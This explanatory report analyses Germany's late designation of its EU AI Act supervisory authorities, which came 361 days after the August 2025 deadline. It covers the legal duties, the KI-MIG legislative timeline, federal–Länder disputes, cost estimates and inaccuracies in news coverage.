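# Germany's missed August 2025 deadline for naming its AI Act authorities

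## What member states had to do by 2 August 2025

When the deadline passed on 2 August 2025, Germany had no law naming the authorities that supervise the EU's AI Act. Its implementing law, the KI-MIG, entered into force 361 days later, on 29 July 2026. The same day, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal regulator of telecoms, energy, post and railways, announced that it was taking over as market surveillance authority. According to the online tracker agentliability-eu.pages.dev (2026), only six of the 27 member states had finished or largely finished formally naming their authorities by April 2026.

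The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions apply from different dates over the following years. It bans a small number of practices and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use in hiring. For some other systems, it requires only that people be told when they are talking to a machine or looking at a generated image. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots.

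Legally, the Act is mostly product regulation, as the federal government stressed in its bill for the KI-MIG, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundestag, 2026). The Act takes its system of supervision from older EU law on goods such as machinery, lifts and medical devices. Manufacturers assess a product before they sell it, independent bodies certify some of the riskier kinds, and public authorities check what reaches the market. The EU leaves most of this checking to the member states, so each needed authorities in place before most of the rules took effect.

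### The duty and its date

Article 70(1) of the AI Act requires every member state to "establish or designate" at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 70* page. One body may do both jobs. A recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu allows a state to choose any kind of public entity, but the entity must work independently and without bias. Under Article 70(2), the state must make one market surveillance authority its single point of contact and tell the Commission which authorities it has and what each one does.

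The deadline for designating authorities follows from Article 113, which sets when each part of the Act starts to apply. The general starting date is 2 August 2026, but Article 113(b) brings several parts forward by a year, including the chapter on penalties and all of Chapter VII, which contains Article 70 on designation. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER VII*, the law firm's annotated edition, accordingly marks Article 70 as applying from 2 August 2025. Article 70 itself gives that date only for two other duties, publishing contact details for the authorities and sending the Commission a first report on their money and staff.

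The German government never disputed that it had to designate its authorities by 2 August 2025. Its bill gives that date as the deadline, in the past tense. It interpreted the duty to notify the Commission more leniently. According to the notes to the bill before the Bundestag, only the electronic contact addresses were due on that date, while the names and tasks of the authorities were due a year later, and those of the authorities for AI in regulated products a year after that. This reading is hard to reconcile with Article 113(b), which makes no such distinction within Chapter VII. It would also have helped Germany little, since a state can hardly publish contact details for an authority it has not yet designated.

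### What the authorities do

A market surveillance authority checks AI systems that are on sale or in use and acts against breaches. A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that certify AI systems ("conformity assessment bodies" in EU law) and reports the approved ones to the Commission and the other member states. It has no direct dealings with most AI companies. The "notifying" in its name refers to these reports, not to a state notifying the Commission of its authorities.

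Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use of AI, so a company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible once the high-risk rules apply. The company assesses its own compliance, because the Act requires no outside certifier for this kind of system, so it would probably never deal with a notifying authority. A manufacturer of AI-based medical devices often would, though indirectly, because it needs a certificate from an approved body. In Germany, the Zentralstelle der Länder für Gesundheitsschutz bei Arzneimitteln und Medizinprodukten, an office that the 16 federal states run jointly, approves such bodies.

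The market surveillance authority is the one that the software company has to reckon with. Under the bill before the Bundestag, which left most Annex III uses, including AI at work, to the Bundesnetzagentur, the authority can:

- demand documents, technical specifications and data, and examine the software remotely through a programming interface;
- check whether the company was right to classify its system as high-risk or not;
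- order the company to correct a fault, and restrict or prohibit the product if it fails to do so.

An applicant who suspects that the ranking broke the rules can complain to the authority, as can anyone else with reason to believe there was a breach. The bill made the Bundesnetzagentur the central contact for complaints, so that applicants do not have to work out which of several German authorities is responsible.

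The single point of contact gives foreign authorities one office to approach in cross-border cases, such as when a French authority has a question about the German company's software. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* page describes the office as the central contact for the Commission's AI Office and for the authorities of the other member states. It passes enquiries on to the responsible German body, but this role gives it no say in that body's decisions.

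The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models and has given the work to its AI Office, as the notes to the German bill state explicitly. If the ranking software runs on a language model from another company, the AI Office is responsible for the model and the national authority for the ranking product. *Neue EU-Regeln für KI treten in Kraft* (2025), a news agency report in Junge Welt, noted on 2 August 2025 that rules for general-purpose models began to apply that day. Those rules and the deadline for naming national authorities are easy to confuse because they share a date, but the authorities Germany had failed to name had no part in enforcing the rules for these models.

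### Four separate acts

In news reports, the statement that a country "has named" its authority can refer to four different things, and a country can have done some of them without the others.

A government can choose an authority politically, with ministers announcing a preference or putting a name into a draft, and the chosen body then starts to prepare. Germany was at this stage for a long time. Before the KI-MIG, the Bundesnetzagentur did not yet hold the role of contact point. Its page *Single point of contact (Single Point of Contact)* already listed the role's tasks, but with the caveat "Unless decided otherwise by the new federal government or by the legislature".

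Designation is the legal act that gives an authority its tasks under the AI Act. Germany needed a statute to do this. The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) is dated 22 July 2026 and appeared in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the official gazette, on 28 July. It took effect the next day, as Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) explains.

Notifying the Commission only requires correspondence, so a country can do it before designating an authority. The European Commission marks some names on its list of contact points with an asterisk, which means that the national decision is still awaiting final adoption. A name on that list is therefore weak evidence that a country has met its duty. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey of national authorities, avoids this problem by distinguishing between authorities that governments have announced,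 proposed and designated.

An authority also needs staff and powers. Article 70(3) requires enough permanently available staff with a thorough knowledge of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety, and states must review these needs every year. The German government estimated that the Bundesnetzagentur would need 43 posts, about ten of them for general administration, at a total cost of roughly €13.5 million in 2026. It wanted another 13 posts for the Federal Office for Information Security. These figures, from the bill before the Bundestag, are estimates of need and do not show that anyone had been hired. The government called them uncertain because its authorities had little comparable experience.

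### Why an EU regulation needed a German law

An EU regulation such as the AI Act, unlike a directive, binds companies and citizens without national parliaments first turning it into domestic law. When the German government calculated the cost of its bill, the KI-MIG, it put the added burden on business at zero because companies' duties come from the AI Act and not from the bill.

The Act requires each member state to have a market surveillance authority but leaves some of the choice to the state. Where AI is part of a regulated product such as a machine, the default is the authority that already supervises the product. For banks and insurers, it is the financial supervisor. Hiring software and most other uses in Annex III had no obvious existing authority, so the state had to choose one.

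Fines show the problem most clearly. Article 99 sets the ceilings:

- up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice;
- up to €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties;
- up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or misleading information.

The higher of the two figures applies to large companies and the lower to small ones. Article 99 also requires member states to lay down the rules on penalties, and the AI Act contains no procedure for imposing a fine. Germany has one in its Act on Regulatory Offences (Gesetz über Ordnungswidrigkeiten), but that act covers only offences under federal and state law. The bill before the Bundestag therefore extended it to breaches of the AI Act and named the authorities that may use it.

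The bill also settled some questions that Article 99 leaves open. It barred German authorities from fining public bodies and set a maximum fine of €50,000 for breaches that Article 99 does not list. In the hiring example, an employer commits one of these breaches if it withholds the explanation owed under the Act to people affected by certain high-risk decisions. The bill therefore created some new liability for companies, although the underlying duties came from EU law.

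Under the German constitution, the Basic Law, an authority may interfere with people's rights only if a law allows it, so inspections need a statute. A cabinet decision or ministerial announcement would not have been enough. Unannounced visits to business premises affect the inviolability of the home under Article 13, which German courts extend to workplaces. Article 19 also requires a law that restricts a basic right of this kind to name the right. The bill therefore states that it restricts Article 13, and it limits visits to normal business hours except where there is urgent danger. The Bundestag later adopted the bill with some amendments.

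### When the rules began to apply

The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), which the EU adopted in July 2026, changed some of the AI Act's application dates set in 2024, but many web pages still give the old ones. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, two days before the KI-MIG.

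| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged; two additional bans from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged; the Commission can impose fines from 2 August 2026 |
| National authorities and penalties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except that generative systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
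| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists the December 2026 dates, and the National Law Review confirms that the rules for AI in employment moved to December 2027. The company with the ranking software therefore has 16 more months to comply. The delay doesn't help a company whose product infers employees' emotions at work, because the Act has banned that practice since February 2025, except for medical and safety purposes.

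The Omnibus did not extend the member states' deadline either. The European Commission's consolidated text of Article 70 still contains both mentions of 2 August 2025, and its only amended paragraph concerns guidance for smaller companies.

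## What was reported in August 2025, and how accurate it was

On 31 July 2025, two days before the deadline passed, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, said that Germany had missed it. His office (HmbBfDI) published the statement as a press release, *Frist zur Benennung von KI-Aufsicht abgelaufen* (2025). Fuchs urged the federal government to name the market surveillance authorities quickly. He said that companies and public bodies now lacked a "binding" contact for questions about the AI Act, and that this was also a disadvantage for Germany as a location for AI innovation.

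MLex, a news service on regulation, summarised the statement the same day in *Germany misses AI authority deadline, hurting its AI innovation, says Hamburg DPA* (2025). Euronews had published a longer article by 6 August, Cynthia Kroet's *German government urged to start proper supervision of AI*. It quoted Fuchs, added a warning from Lina Ehrig, head of digital at vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, and cited a Commission official who thought that most member states were late. Dataconomy, a technology news site, retold Kroet's article on 6 August under a headline that called Germany unprepared. All three English-language reports therefore depend heavily on one press release.

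A short report by the German news agency dpa, published in Junge Welt on 2 August, covered the new duties for general-purpose models, such as disclosing the sources of training data, but did not mention that Germany had yet to name its authorities.

Fuchs's account of the facts was largely correct, although he had an interest in the matter. In the same press release, he argued that the AI Act itself makes data protection authorities responsible for high-risk AI in law enforcement, migration and justice, so his office expected to be one of the authorities Germany had yet to name.

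### The deadline and the letter to Brussels

Germany missed the deadline. Fuchs announced this before the deadline had passed, but he was unlikely to be wrong, because the government had not yet adopted a bill and could not have put a law into force in the two days left. The state of Hessen later confirmed it in its comments on the digital ministry's draft law, writing that the EU's deadline had already expired and that action was urgent. The Weizenbaum-Institut, a German research institute, also found that Germany had missed the deadline.

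Fuchs and Kroet described the missed duty differently, however. Fuchs wrote about naming the authorities, while Kroet wrote that Germany had missed the deadline "to notify the European Commission" of the authorities it had appointed. Her wording suggests that Germany had only failed to report its appointments, but it had not made any. The Commission told member states both to designate authorities and to notify it of them, but it linked its warning of a possible infringement procedure to the failure to designate an authority.

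Germany could have given the Commission a provisional contact by letter before its law passed, since a letter requires no statute, but there is no clear public evidence that it formally did so. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Frequently Asked Questions* listed setting up the single point of contact only among the agency's preparations. According to the tracker agentliability-eu.pages.dev, the Commission's list in April 2026 acknowledged pending designations from Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. The tracker placed Germany among the 18 states that were still drafting or consulting, or had published no usable proposal. If Germany had formally put the Bundesnetzagentur forward by then, it would probably have appeared with the other three. Officials in Bonn and Brussels may have been in touch informally.

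### Which draft existed on the day

A German draft naming the Bundesnetzagentur existed on 2 August 2025, but it came from the previous government. The ministries for economic affairs and justice had written this draft, the KIMÜG, in December 2024 as part of the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*. Sections 2 and 5 would have made the Bundesnetzagentur the market surveillance authority, the notifying authority and the single point of contact, with exceptions for areas such as financial services. The cabinet never adopted the draft, so it gave the agency no powers.

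The new digital ministry, the BMDS (2025), produced the draft that eventually became the KI-MIG. The published version is dated 11 September 2025, so an account that places it in August 2025 is at least 40 days too early.

Earlier versions did circulate, but the earliest evidence of them dates from after the deadline. On 28 August, Bayern Innovativ's *Federal Network Agency to become AI watchdog* (2025) reproduced an article from the energy news service E&M powernews, whose editors had a copy of the BMDS draft. On 4 September, the state data protection authorities (Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder) quoted from a BMDS draft in *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (2025) and sharply criticised its plans for sensitive areas such as policing. They also mentioned that the formal consultation of the Länder and associations was still to come.

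The ministry had evidently built on the older text. E&M powernews reported 129 new posts at the Bundesnetzagentur and staff costs of €9.8 million a year, and both figures match the KIMÜG. Estimated one-off IT spending had risen from €2 million to about €3 million, and the ministry now planned €6.3 million a year for items such as a test environment for companies and a digital registry. The BMDS may well have been working on this version on 2 August. At that point the public could read only the abandoned KIMÜG, which made the Bundesnetzagentur the likely choice but did not bind the new government.

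### Whom companies could ask

Fuchs said that companies and public bodies lacked their "binding" contact (*verbindlicher Ansprechpartner*). Kroet kept the adjective in English, but MLex left it out, so its report that companies "lack contact points for questions" was wrong.

The Bundesnetzagentur opened its AI Service Desk in July 2025, according to GLACIS (2026), a vendor's compliance guide, so companies could ask questions there before the deadline passed. The Bundesnetzagentur says the desk provides information and guidance, especially to small and medium-sized companies and start-ups. The desk offers an online tool for a first estimate of an AI system's risk level, news of European guidelines and codes of practice, and help with training staff to understand AI.

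The desk had no enforcement powers, and its guidance could not settle a company's legal position. In August 2025, a company selling software for ranking job applicants could have used the tool to estimate whether its product counted as high-risk. It could not have asked the authority that would later check the product, because Germany had not yet designated one by law. If a regulator later disagreed with the estimate, the tool's result would have given the company little defence.

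The uncertainty was greater for public bodies. Fuchs noted that nobody had settled who would supervise AI products in parts of the public sector, such as schools. A ministry of education therefore did not even know whether to expect a federal agency, a state authority or the data protection commissioner as its regulator. Fuchs's office was receiving many requests for advice and was training staff to examine AI systems so that it would be ready once it had a legal mandate. The headline about an "unprepared" Germany did not reflect this work or the Bundesnetzagentur's.

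*AI Act*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons on the autumn consultation, quotes the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, as calling it "crucial" that AI developers and users have clear and competent contacts. The government also said, after the deadline had passed, that it was "working at full speed" to bring the draft to the cabinet.

### What companies could do without supervision

vzbv's warning went beyond a lack of advice. Without supervision, as Kroet reported it, companies could use AI to manipulate consumers or exploit their weaknesses, for instance by analysing voices in real time in call centres. Ehrig said that an authority needed to watch for such practices and act against violations, and that this had not happened so far.

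The practice that worried vzbv, analysing callers' emotions, predated the missed deadline. vzbv's *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!* (2025), its October comment on the draft law, discussed the practice again, and vzbv's second paper of the same name (2026), written for a Bundestag hearing, cited a 2023 report on it by the television news programme Tagesschau.

Two of the AI Act's bans come close to what vzbv described, and both had applied to companies since February 2025. The first covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour. The second covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so.

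This is a high threshold for a call centre. If software detects hesitation in a caller's voice and prompts the agent to offer a more expensive phone tariff, the caller may be annoyed, but a few extra euros a month is probably not significant harm. Software that steers people in financial distress towards ruinous loans is much more likely to be banned. The separate ban on inferring emotions covers workplaces and education, so it protects the call centre's employees but not its callers.

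The Act has other rules for emotion recognition, including a duty to tell people when a company is using it on them. That duty applied only from August 2026, and the requirements for high-risk systems apply later still. Much of the voice analysis that vzbv feared would therefore not have breached the Act in August 2025, even if Germany had named its authority on time.

The missing authority made a real difference for banned practices, because no German body could investigate or fine a company for breaching the AI Act's bans. The Bundesnetzagentur became responsible for enforcing the bans and handling complaints about prohibited practices only when the KI-MIG took effect on 29 July 2026.

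It is less clear how much Germany would have achieved by naming its authorities on time. In a 2026 report on whether to revise the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, the European Commission said that the rules for enforcing the bans apply only from 2 August 2026, 18 months after the bans themselves. The chapter on penalties, by contrast, has applied since August 2025. These dates are compatible if the Commission meant the Act's separate chapter on market surveillance, which contains powers to investigate AI systems and order corrections. The EU did not bring forward that chapter's start date.

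In that case, a country that named its authority on time could provide for fines but had to rely on national law for most of the powers needed to establish a breach. Germany could have done this through the KIMÜG, which would have given its authorities the inspection powers of the EU's general market surveillance regulation as soon as it took effect. In the end, the KI-MIG arrived four days before the Act's own enforcement rules. Germany therefore lost up to a year in which it could have acted against banned practices. The delay did not affect enforcement of the high-risk rules, which did not yet apply.

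Germany may never be able to fine some violations from that year. Its Act on Regulatory Offences allows a fine only if a law already provided for one when the offence took place. The AI Act set ceilings for fines from August 2025, so a lawyer could argue that this condition was met, but Germany had no rules of its own for imposing them. It is therefore doubtful that Germany could fine a company for a practice it ended before 29 July 2026. A company that continued the practice after that date cannot use the earlier lack of German rules as a defence.

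Other laws, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applied throughout. A caller's voice is personal data when it can be linked to the caller, so a company needs a legal basis under the GDPR to analyse it and must inform the caller. Data protection authorities could investigate and impose fines under that law without waiting for the KI-MIG. Kroet noted that Fuchs's office had questioned Meta about its AI tools earlier in 2025. Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen* argues that data protection authorities usually matter more to companies using AI than the Bundesnetzagentur does, even now that Germany has designated it.

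Ehrig was right that no authority was watching for breaches of the AI Act, but companies that manipulated customers still ran a legal risk under consumer law. The German Act against Unfair Competition prohibits misleading and aggressive sales practices whether or not a company uses AI, and consumer associations, including vzbv itself, can sue companies under it. However, someone would have had to discover the practice first, and a lawsuit is a weaker check than an inspection by an authority that can demand to see the software.

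### Two later misunderstandings

The missing law did not suspend the AI Act in Germany, and GLACIS correctly told its readers to comply regardless of how far the KI-MIG had progressed. In September 2025, for example, it was illegal for an employer in Munich or Rome to use software to infer the emotions of staff, unless the purpose was medical or related to safety. Most of the Act's duties did not yet apply in any member state, which helps explain the mistaken belief that the Act was suspended in Germany.

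Agent Liability, a 2026 compliance guide for companies that use AI agents, makes the opposite error of saying that Germany met the deadline. It states that Germany designated the Bundesnetzagentur as market surveillance authority and the national accreditation body DAkkS as notifying authority "within that deadline", and it counts Germany among the minority of member states that were on time.

The government's own bill disproves this, because when it reached the Bundestag in March 2026, it still treated naming the authorities as a task for the new law. The guide's account also doesn't match the draft that existed in August 2025. Under the KIMÜG, the Bundesnetzagentur itself was to be the general notifying authority, and DAkkS was only to assess and monitor the certifiers.

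The guide has other signs of hasty work. It gives the wrong full name for the KI-MIG and presents the cabinet's approval in February 2026 as if it had already given the Bundesnetzagentur its powers. Notes reading "VERIFY" remain in the published text, two of them next to statements about whether parliament had passed the law. The tracker at agentliability-eu.pages.dev, apparently a sister site, had the correct status in April 2026.

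The article that Bayern Innovativ reproduced on 28 August 2025 contained a milder version of the mistake. It used the heading "Within the EU deadline", although it explained that member states had to designate their authorities "by August 2025 at the latest" and Germany was already 26 days late. It also reported that BDEW, the association of the energy and water industries, welcomed the "timely implementation" of the EU's requirements. The heading may refer to August 2026, which the article gives as the date when the requirements become binding across the EU.

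## Why the German law came 361 days late

Germany wrote its first draft late, and the change of government in 2025 then stopped work on it. These delays explain why Germany missed the deadline, but not why the law took until the following summer. The BMDS had a draft 40 days after the deadline, and the government took another 321 days to turn it into law.

| Date | Step | Days after the deadline |
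|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ministerial draft of the KIMÜG | – |
| 23 February 2025 | Federal election | – |
| 6 May 2025 | New government takes office | – |
| 11 September 2025 | Ministerial draft of the KI-MIG | 40 |
| 11 February 2026 | Cabinet adopts the bill | 193 |
| 27 March 2026 | Bundesrat gives its opinion | 237 |
| 11 June 2026 | Bundestag passes the law | 313 |
| 10 July 2026 | Bundesrat's period for challenging the law ends | 342 |
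| 28 July 2026 | Publication | 360 |
| 29 July 2026 | Entry into force | 361 |

Almost half of the 321 days passed before the bill reached the cabinet. The government then tried to save time by marking the bill as particularly urgent when it sent it to the Bundesrat, the chamber where the Länder governments sit. It could then send the bill to the Bundestag on 9 March without waiting for the Bundesrat's opinion.

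The Bundestag first debated the bill on 20 March and held an expert hearing three days later, but its digital committee did not finish work on the bill until 10 June. According to the committee's report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), some of the late amendments adapted the bill to the Digital Omnibus, which the EU had not yet formally adopted. These changes may also have added some delay.

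The 10 July date is the time limit given in the document that sent the law to the Bundesrat. The Bundesrat may have dealt with the law earlier, and must have done so by 22 July, when the federal president signed it. The text in the Bundesgesetzblatt shows that the law did not need the Bundesrat's consent, so the Bundesrat could not have vetoed it.

### The change of government

The coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats broke up on 6 November 2024, three months after the AI Act entered into force. The ministries for economic affairs and justice therefore wrote the KIMÜG for a minority government that was heading for an early election. When Friedrich Merz's government took office in May 2025, it had 88 days until the deadline and also had to set up a new digital ministry.

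Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, said Germany was late simply because of the change of government, and that nobody in the AI field was really to blame. He was speaking at a press briefing of the Science Media Center, a German service for journalists, before the cabinet had adopted the bill.

Hacker is probably right about the August 2025 deadline, since a new government would have struggled to draft a bill, get ministries to agree on it and take it through both chambers in 88 days. But the old government had three months before its coalition collapsed, and it did not produce a draft until December. The change of government also does little to explain the 153 days between the BMDS draft and the cabinet's decision.

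*The AI Act in Germany*, a June 2026 paper by Monsees and Fuß for the Berlin research institute IEP, also partly blames the change of government. It adds a legal reason, the principle of discontinuity, under which unfinished bills lapse at the end of the Bundestag's term and have to be introduced again.

That rule cannot have stopped the KIMÜG, which never reached the Bundestag. The two ministries' draft was still missing the costs for the financial regulator BaFin, the Länder and others, with a note to add them before the cabinet stage. Legally, the new government could have taken up the text on its first day. The rule may have mattered indirectly, since there was little point in rushing a bill into a parliament that was about to end.

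A rough calculation suggests that Germany would have been late even without an election. The KI-MIG took 321 days from ministerial draft to entry into force. Assuming the KIMÜG draft appeared in mid-December 2024, the same pace would have brought it into force around 1 November 2025, 91 days after the deadline. To be on time at that pace, the ministries would have needed a draft by mid-September 2024, about six weeks after the AI Act entered into force.

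On this estimate, the late start accounts for about three months of the delay, and the change of government and everything after it for the other nine. But the estimate rests on the pace of a single law. A government with the deadline still ahead of it might have hurried more, and the KI-MIG had an older text to build on. Still, the KIMÜG would probably have run into the same dispute with the Länder, because it also put their authorities under federal supervision.

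### Who should supervise AI in policing and justice

Article 74(8) of the AI Act limits who can supervise high-risk AI used in law enforcement, migration and border control, the courts and elections, including biometric systems used for these purposes. A member state must choose either its data protection authorities or "any other authority" that it designates under the conditions of Articles 41 to 44 of Directive 2016/680, the EU's directive on data protection in policing and criminal justice. Those articles require, among other things, complete independence, separate staff and budget, a transparent appointment procedure and members with experience of data protection.

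Both ministerial drafts relied on the "any other authority" option and set up the UKIM, a chamber made up of the Bundesnetzagentur's president and two vice-presidents, which decides by majority and takes no instructions. The BMDS draft strengthened the chamber a little by making staff answer only to it while working for it, and by requiring it to report to the Bundestag every year.

Hamburg's commissioner, Fuchs, reads the option more narrowly, as meant for countries that have given data protection in policing to some other body, which Germany has not done. Hacker also thought the chamber might breach EU law. He argued that supervising the police is mainly about fundamental rights, whereas market surveillance is about companies and their products. He said Germany should follow the rule even if it disliked it. But he spoke as if the Act allowed only data protection authorities, so his argument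 doesn't settle whether the chamber could qualify as another authority.

The chamber fits some of the directive's conditions better than others. It is clearly free from instructions on paper, but it has no budget of its own and borrows its staff from the Bundesnetzagentur. The section that sets it up does not require its members to know anything about data protection. Its three members also run the Bundesnetzagentur, which the BMDS partly supervises, according to the budget figures in the government's bill. They may therefore have to follow a ministry's instructions when running the agency but refuse them when acting as the chamber.

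In support of the chamber, the ministry argued that data protection authorities had little experience of product regulation, and that several authorities would interpret the rules differently and compete for the few AI specialists available. Hacker accepted part of this argument, since giving the work to the data protection authorities would have split it between a federal commissioner and 17 authorities in the Länder.

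The Bundesrat asked the government to check the chamber again to avoid an infringement procedure. The federal government (Bundesregierung, 2026) replied that it had already examined the question thoroughly and that the chamber met the conditions of Articles 41 to 44, but it did not explain how the chamber met each one. The chamber is defensible, but only the EU's Court of Justice could definitively settle whether it meets those conditions.

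Hacker also suggested that this dispute was holding up the bill because the government might be reconsidering whether to risk an infringement procedure. He called this "pure speculation", and little evidence supports it. Journalists had expected the bill he was discussing the day before the briefing, which was already months after the missed deadline. The cabinet then adopted a bill that kept the chamber with the same three members, so if ministers did reconsider, they changed very little.

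### The dispute with the Länder

The cabinet's bill changed who would supervise public bodies in the Länder. Under the BMDS draft, the Bundesnetzagentur or its chamber would have supervised a state school authority that used AI to grade pupils or a state police force that used face recognition.

Under the Basic Law, the Länder run most public administration, including schools and most of the police and courts. Several of them objected that a federal agency could not oversee their authorities in these fields, and data protection authorities agreed. The BMDS had relied partly on the federal power to legislate on the economy, but a school authority that develops AI for its own use does not operate in a market. Hacker, who favoured a single supervisor, doubted that the draft was constitutional on this point and thought it needed agreements with the Länder.

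As a concession, section 2(6) of the bill has authorities named in state law supervise public bodies of the Länder, including local authorities, when they use or supply AI. Monsees and Fuß describe this as a compromise that respects the constitution but risks fragmented supervision.

The Bundesrat then complained about this fragmentation in its opinion of 27 March. It warned that many state authorities could interpret the rules differently and examine the same system several times. It gave the example of tax software, which one of the Länder develops for all the others, so up to 16 authorities could assess the same program. The Bundesrat wanted the Länder to be able to transfer their supervision to a federal authority by treaty, and the Bundesnetzagentur to supervise AI in regulated products as well.

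The Länder objected to a federal law that put their police and schools under a federal agency, but a treaty would let each of them agree to that arrangement. The chancellor and the heads of the Länder governments had also decided in December 2025 to pool work of this kind and named the AI Act as a suitable area.

The government refused to move regulated products to the Bundesnetzagentur. It argued that the risk of an AI system depends on the product it is part of, so one authority should assess both, and companies should keep the authority they already know. It promised to consider the treaty option, but section 2(6) of the enacted law does not include it. The Bundesrat had also asked for the Länder to have at least twelve months to set up their authorities, but the law took effect the day after publication, making the Länder responsible at once.

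The compromise also made the UKIM less important. Most German police forces belong to the Länder, and the Bundesrat noted that the chamber would cover only federal use of AI. Each Land can now choose its data protection authority to supervise its police. Hamburg's parliament may therefore give Fuchs part of what the federal parliament did not.

The formal consultation of the Länder began only after the deadline, so none of this explains why Germany missed it. It better explains why progress was slow in the autumn and winter. The Bundesrat reported that the Länder's cost figures came from surveys in October 2025 and January 2026, so the government was still collecting them a few weeks before the cabinet's decision.

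### Staff and costs

The ministries were also still negotiating the budget, so the BMDS draft of September 2025 left out the figures. The August version still had the KIMÜG's 129 posts for the Bundesnetzagentur, but the bill had only 43.

| Bundesnetzagentur | KIMÜG, from 2027 | Government bill, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist posts | 99.7 | 33.2 |
| General administration posts | 29.3 | 9.8 |
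| Staff, related costs and overheads per year | €17.0 million | €6.2 million |
| IT and other running costs per year | €1.4 million | €6.3 million |
| One-off costs | €2 million | €3 million |

The two sets of figures for the agency itself are reasonably comparable, because both separate specialists from general administration and add overheads at 29.4%. The older plan, the KIMÜG, would have provided about 36 posts in 2025 and 103 in 2026 before reaching 129 in 2027, so the bill's staffing was well below it in every year from 2026. Total annual spending fell by only about a third, because the bill set aside much more for IT and other running costs.

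Unlike the KIMÜG, however, the bill did not make the agency the general notifying authority or have it supervise state bodies. This lighter workload may explain some of the cut, but the bill's budget summary does not show how much.

The two drafts can't be compared for the country as a whole because the KIMÜG gave no figures for other authorities, so comparing 129 posts with 43 exaggerates how much cheaper German AI supervision became. Besides the new posts at the Federal Office for Information Security, the bill added eight at ZITiS, which develops technology for the security services, and five at the federal institute for occupational safety. It also estimated about €1 million a year for the federal data protection commissioner. It put the extra cost across all levels of government at about €49 million a year, of which the Länder and local authorities would bear €33.1 million.

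The cost estimate for the Länder is the weakest of these. The Bundesrat said that the Länder had too little time to produce valid estimates, and that nobody yet knew how the supervision would work in practice. It found the estimate of €28,000 for their one-off costs unrealistic. That is hard to dispute, since it comes to €1,750 for each of the 16 Länder to set up new authorities. The Bundesrat wanted the federal government to pay.

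### What the law settled

The enacted law kept the structure of the cabinet's bill. Section 2 divides market surveillance by who uses the AI and for what:

| Use of AI | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| Most private uses, such as software for ranking job applicants | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | The authority already responsible for the product |
| Regulated financial business, such as credit checks by a bank | Usually BaFin |
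| High-risk uses in policing, border control, justice and elections | The chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur |
| Use by public bodies of the Länder and local authorities | Authorities named in state law |
| Journalism and advertising by media companies | Authorities named in state law |

The same company can have two supervisors. BaFin supervises the AI a bank uses to check customers' credit, while the Bundesnetzagentur supervises any AI the bank uses to choose staff. The Bundesrat feared that companies would constantly have to ask which authority was in charge, but the government expected the answer to be obvious in most cases.

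Unusually, the Bundesnetzagentur may use its enforcement powers against federal tax offices only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two cannot agree within a set period, the case passes to the ministry, which then supervises offices in its own field. This is hard to reconcile with the AI Act's requirement that authorities be independent.

Section 3 assigns the role of notifying authority to the bodies that already do this work for regulated products. For biometric systems, the Federal Office for Information Security fills the role until Germany designates an authority under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. That authority then takes over. The Bundesrat saw a gap in coverage of the other high-risk uses in Annex III. The government answered that these uses needed no notifying authority because the AI Act does not require outside certification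 for them.

A coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur gives other authorities expert help on request and works towards common answers to legal questions. The Bundestag added training and recommendations on how to examine AI systems to its tasks, and allowed it to set up a joint committee of federal and state authorities. The recommendations are not binding, so the centre cannot force a state authority to change its interpretation.

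The governing parties, CDU/CSU and SPD, supported the bill in committee, the AfD and the Greens opposed it, and Die Linke abstained. The Greens said they could not understand why the government had presented the bill only in March 2026, although they had run the economics ministry when it helped to write the KIMÜG. They wanted more resources and truly independent supervision, and said the amendments took up too little of the advice from the March hearing, where the experts included representatives of the digital industry association Bitkom and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. The AfD complained of a bloated bureaucracy. Die Linke doubted that a chamber with the same leadership as the Bundesnetzagentur was independent enough.

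The committee's majority answered that the law used existing structures instead of creating new bureaucracy, and that reviews would show whether they worked. The government must carry out the first review within 18 months, by the end of January 2028, and a fuller one within three years. By the first review, the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring will have applied for less than two months.

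## How other member states did

Germany was one of at least 21 member states that missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for designating both kinds of authority. At least ten of the 27 member states, including Germany, had designated both by the end of July 2026.

### How many states were on time

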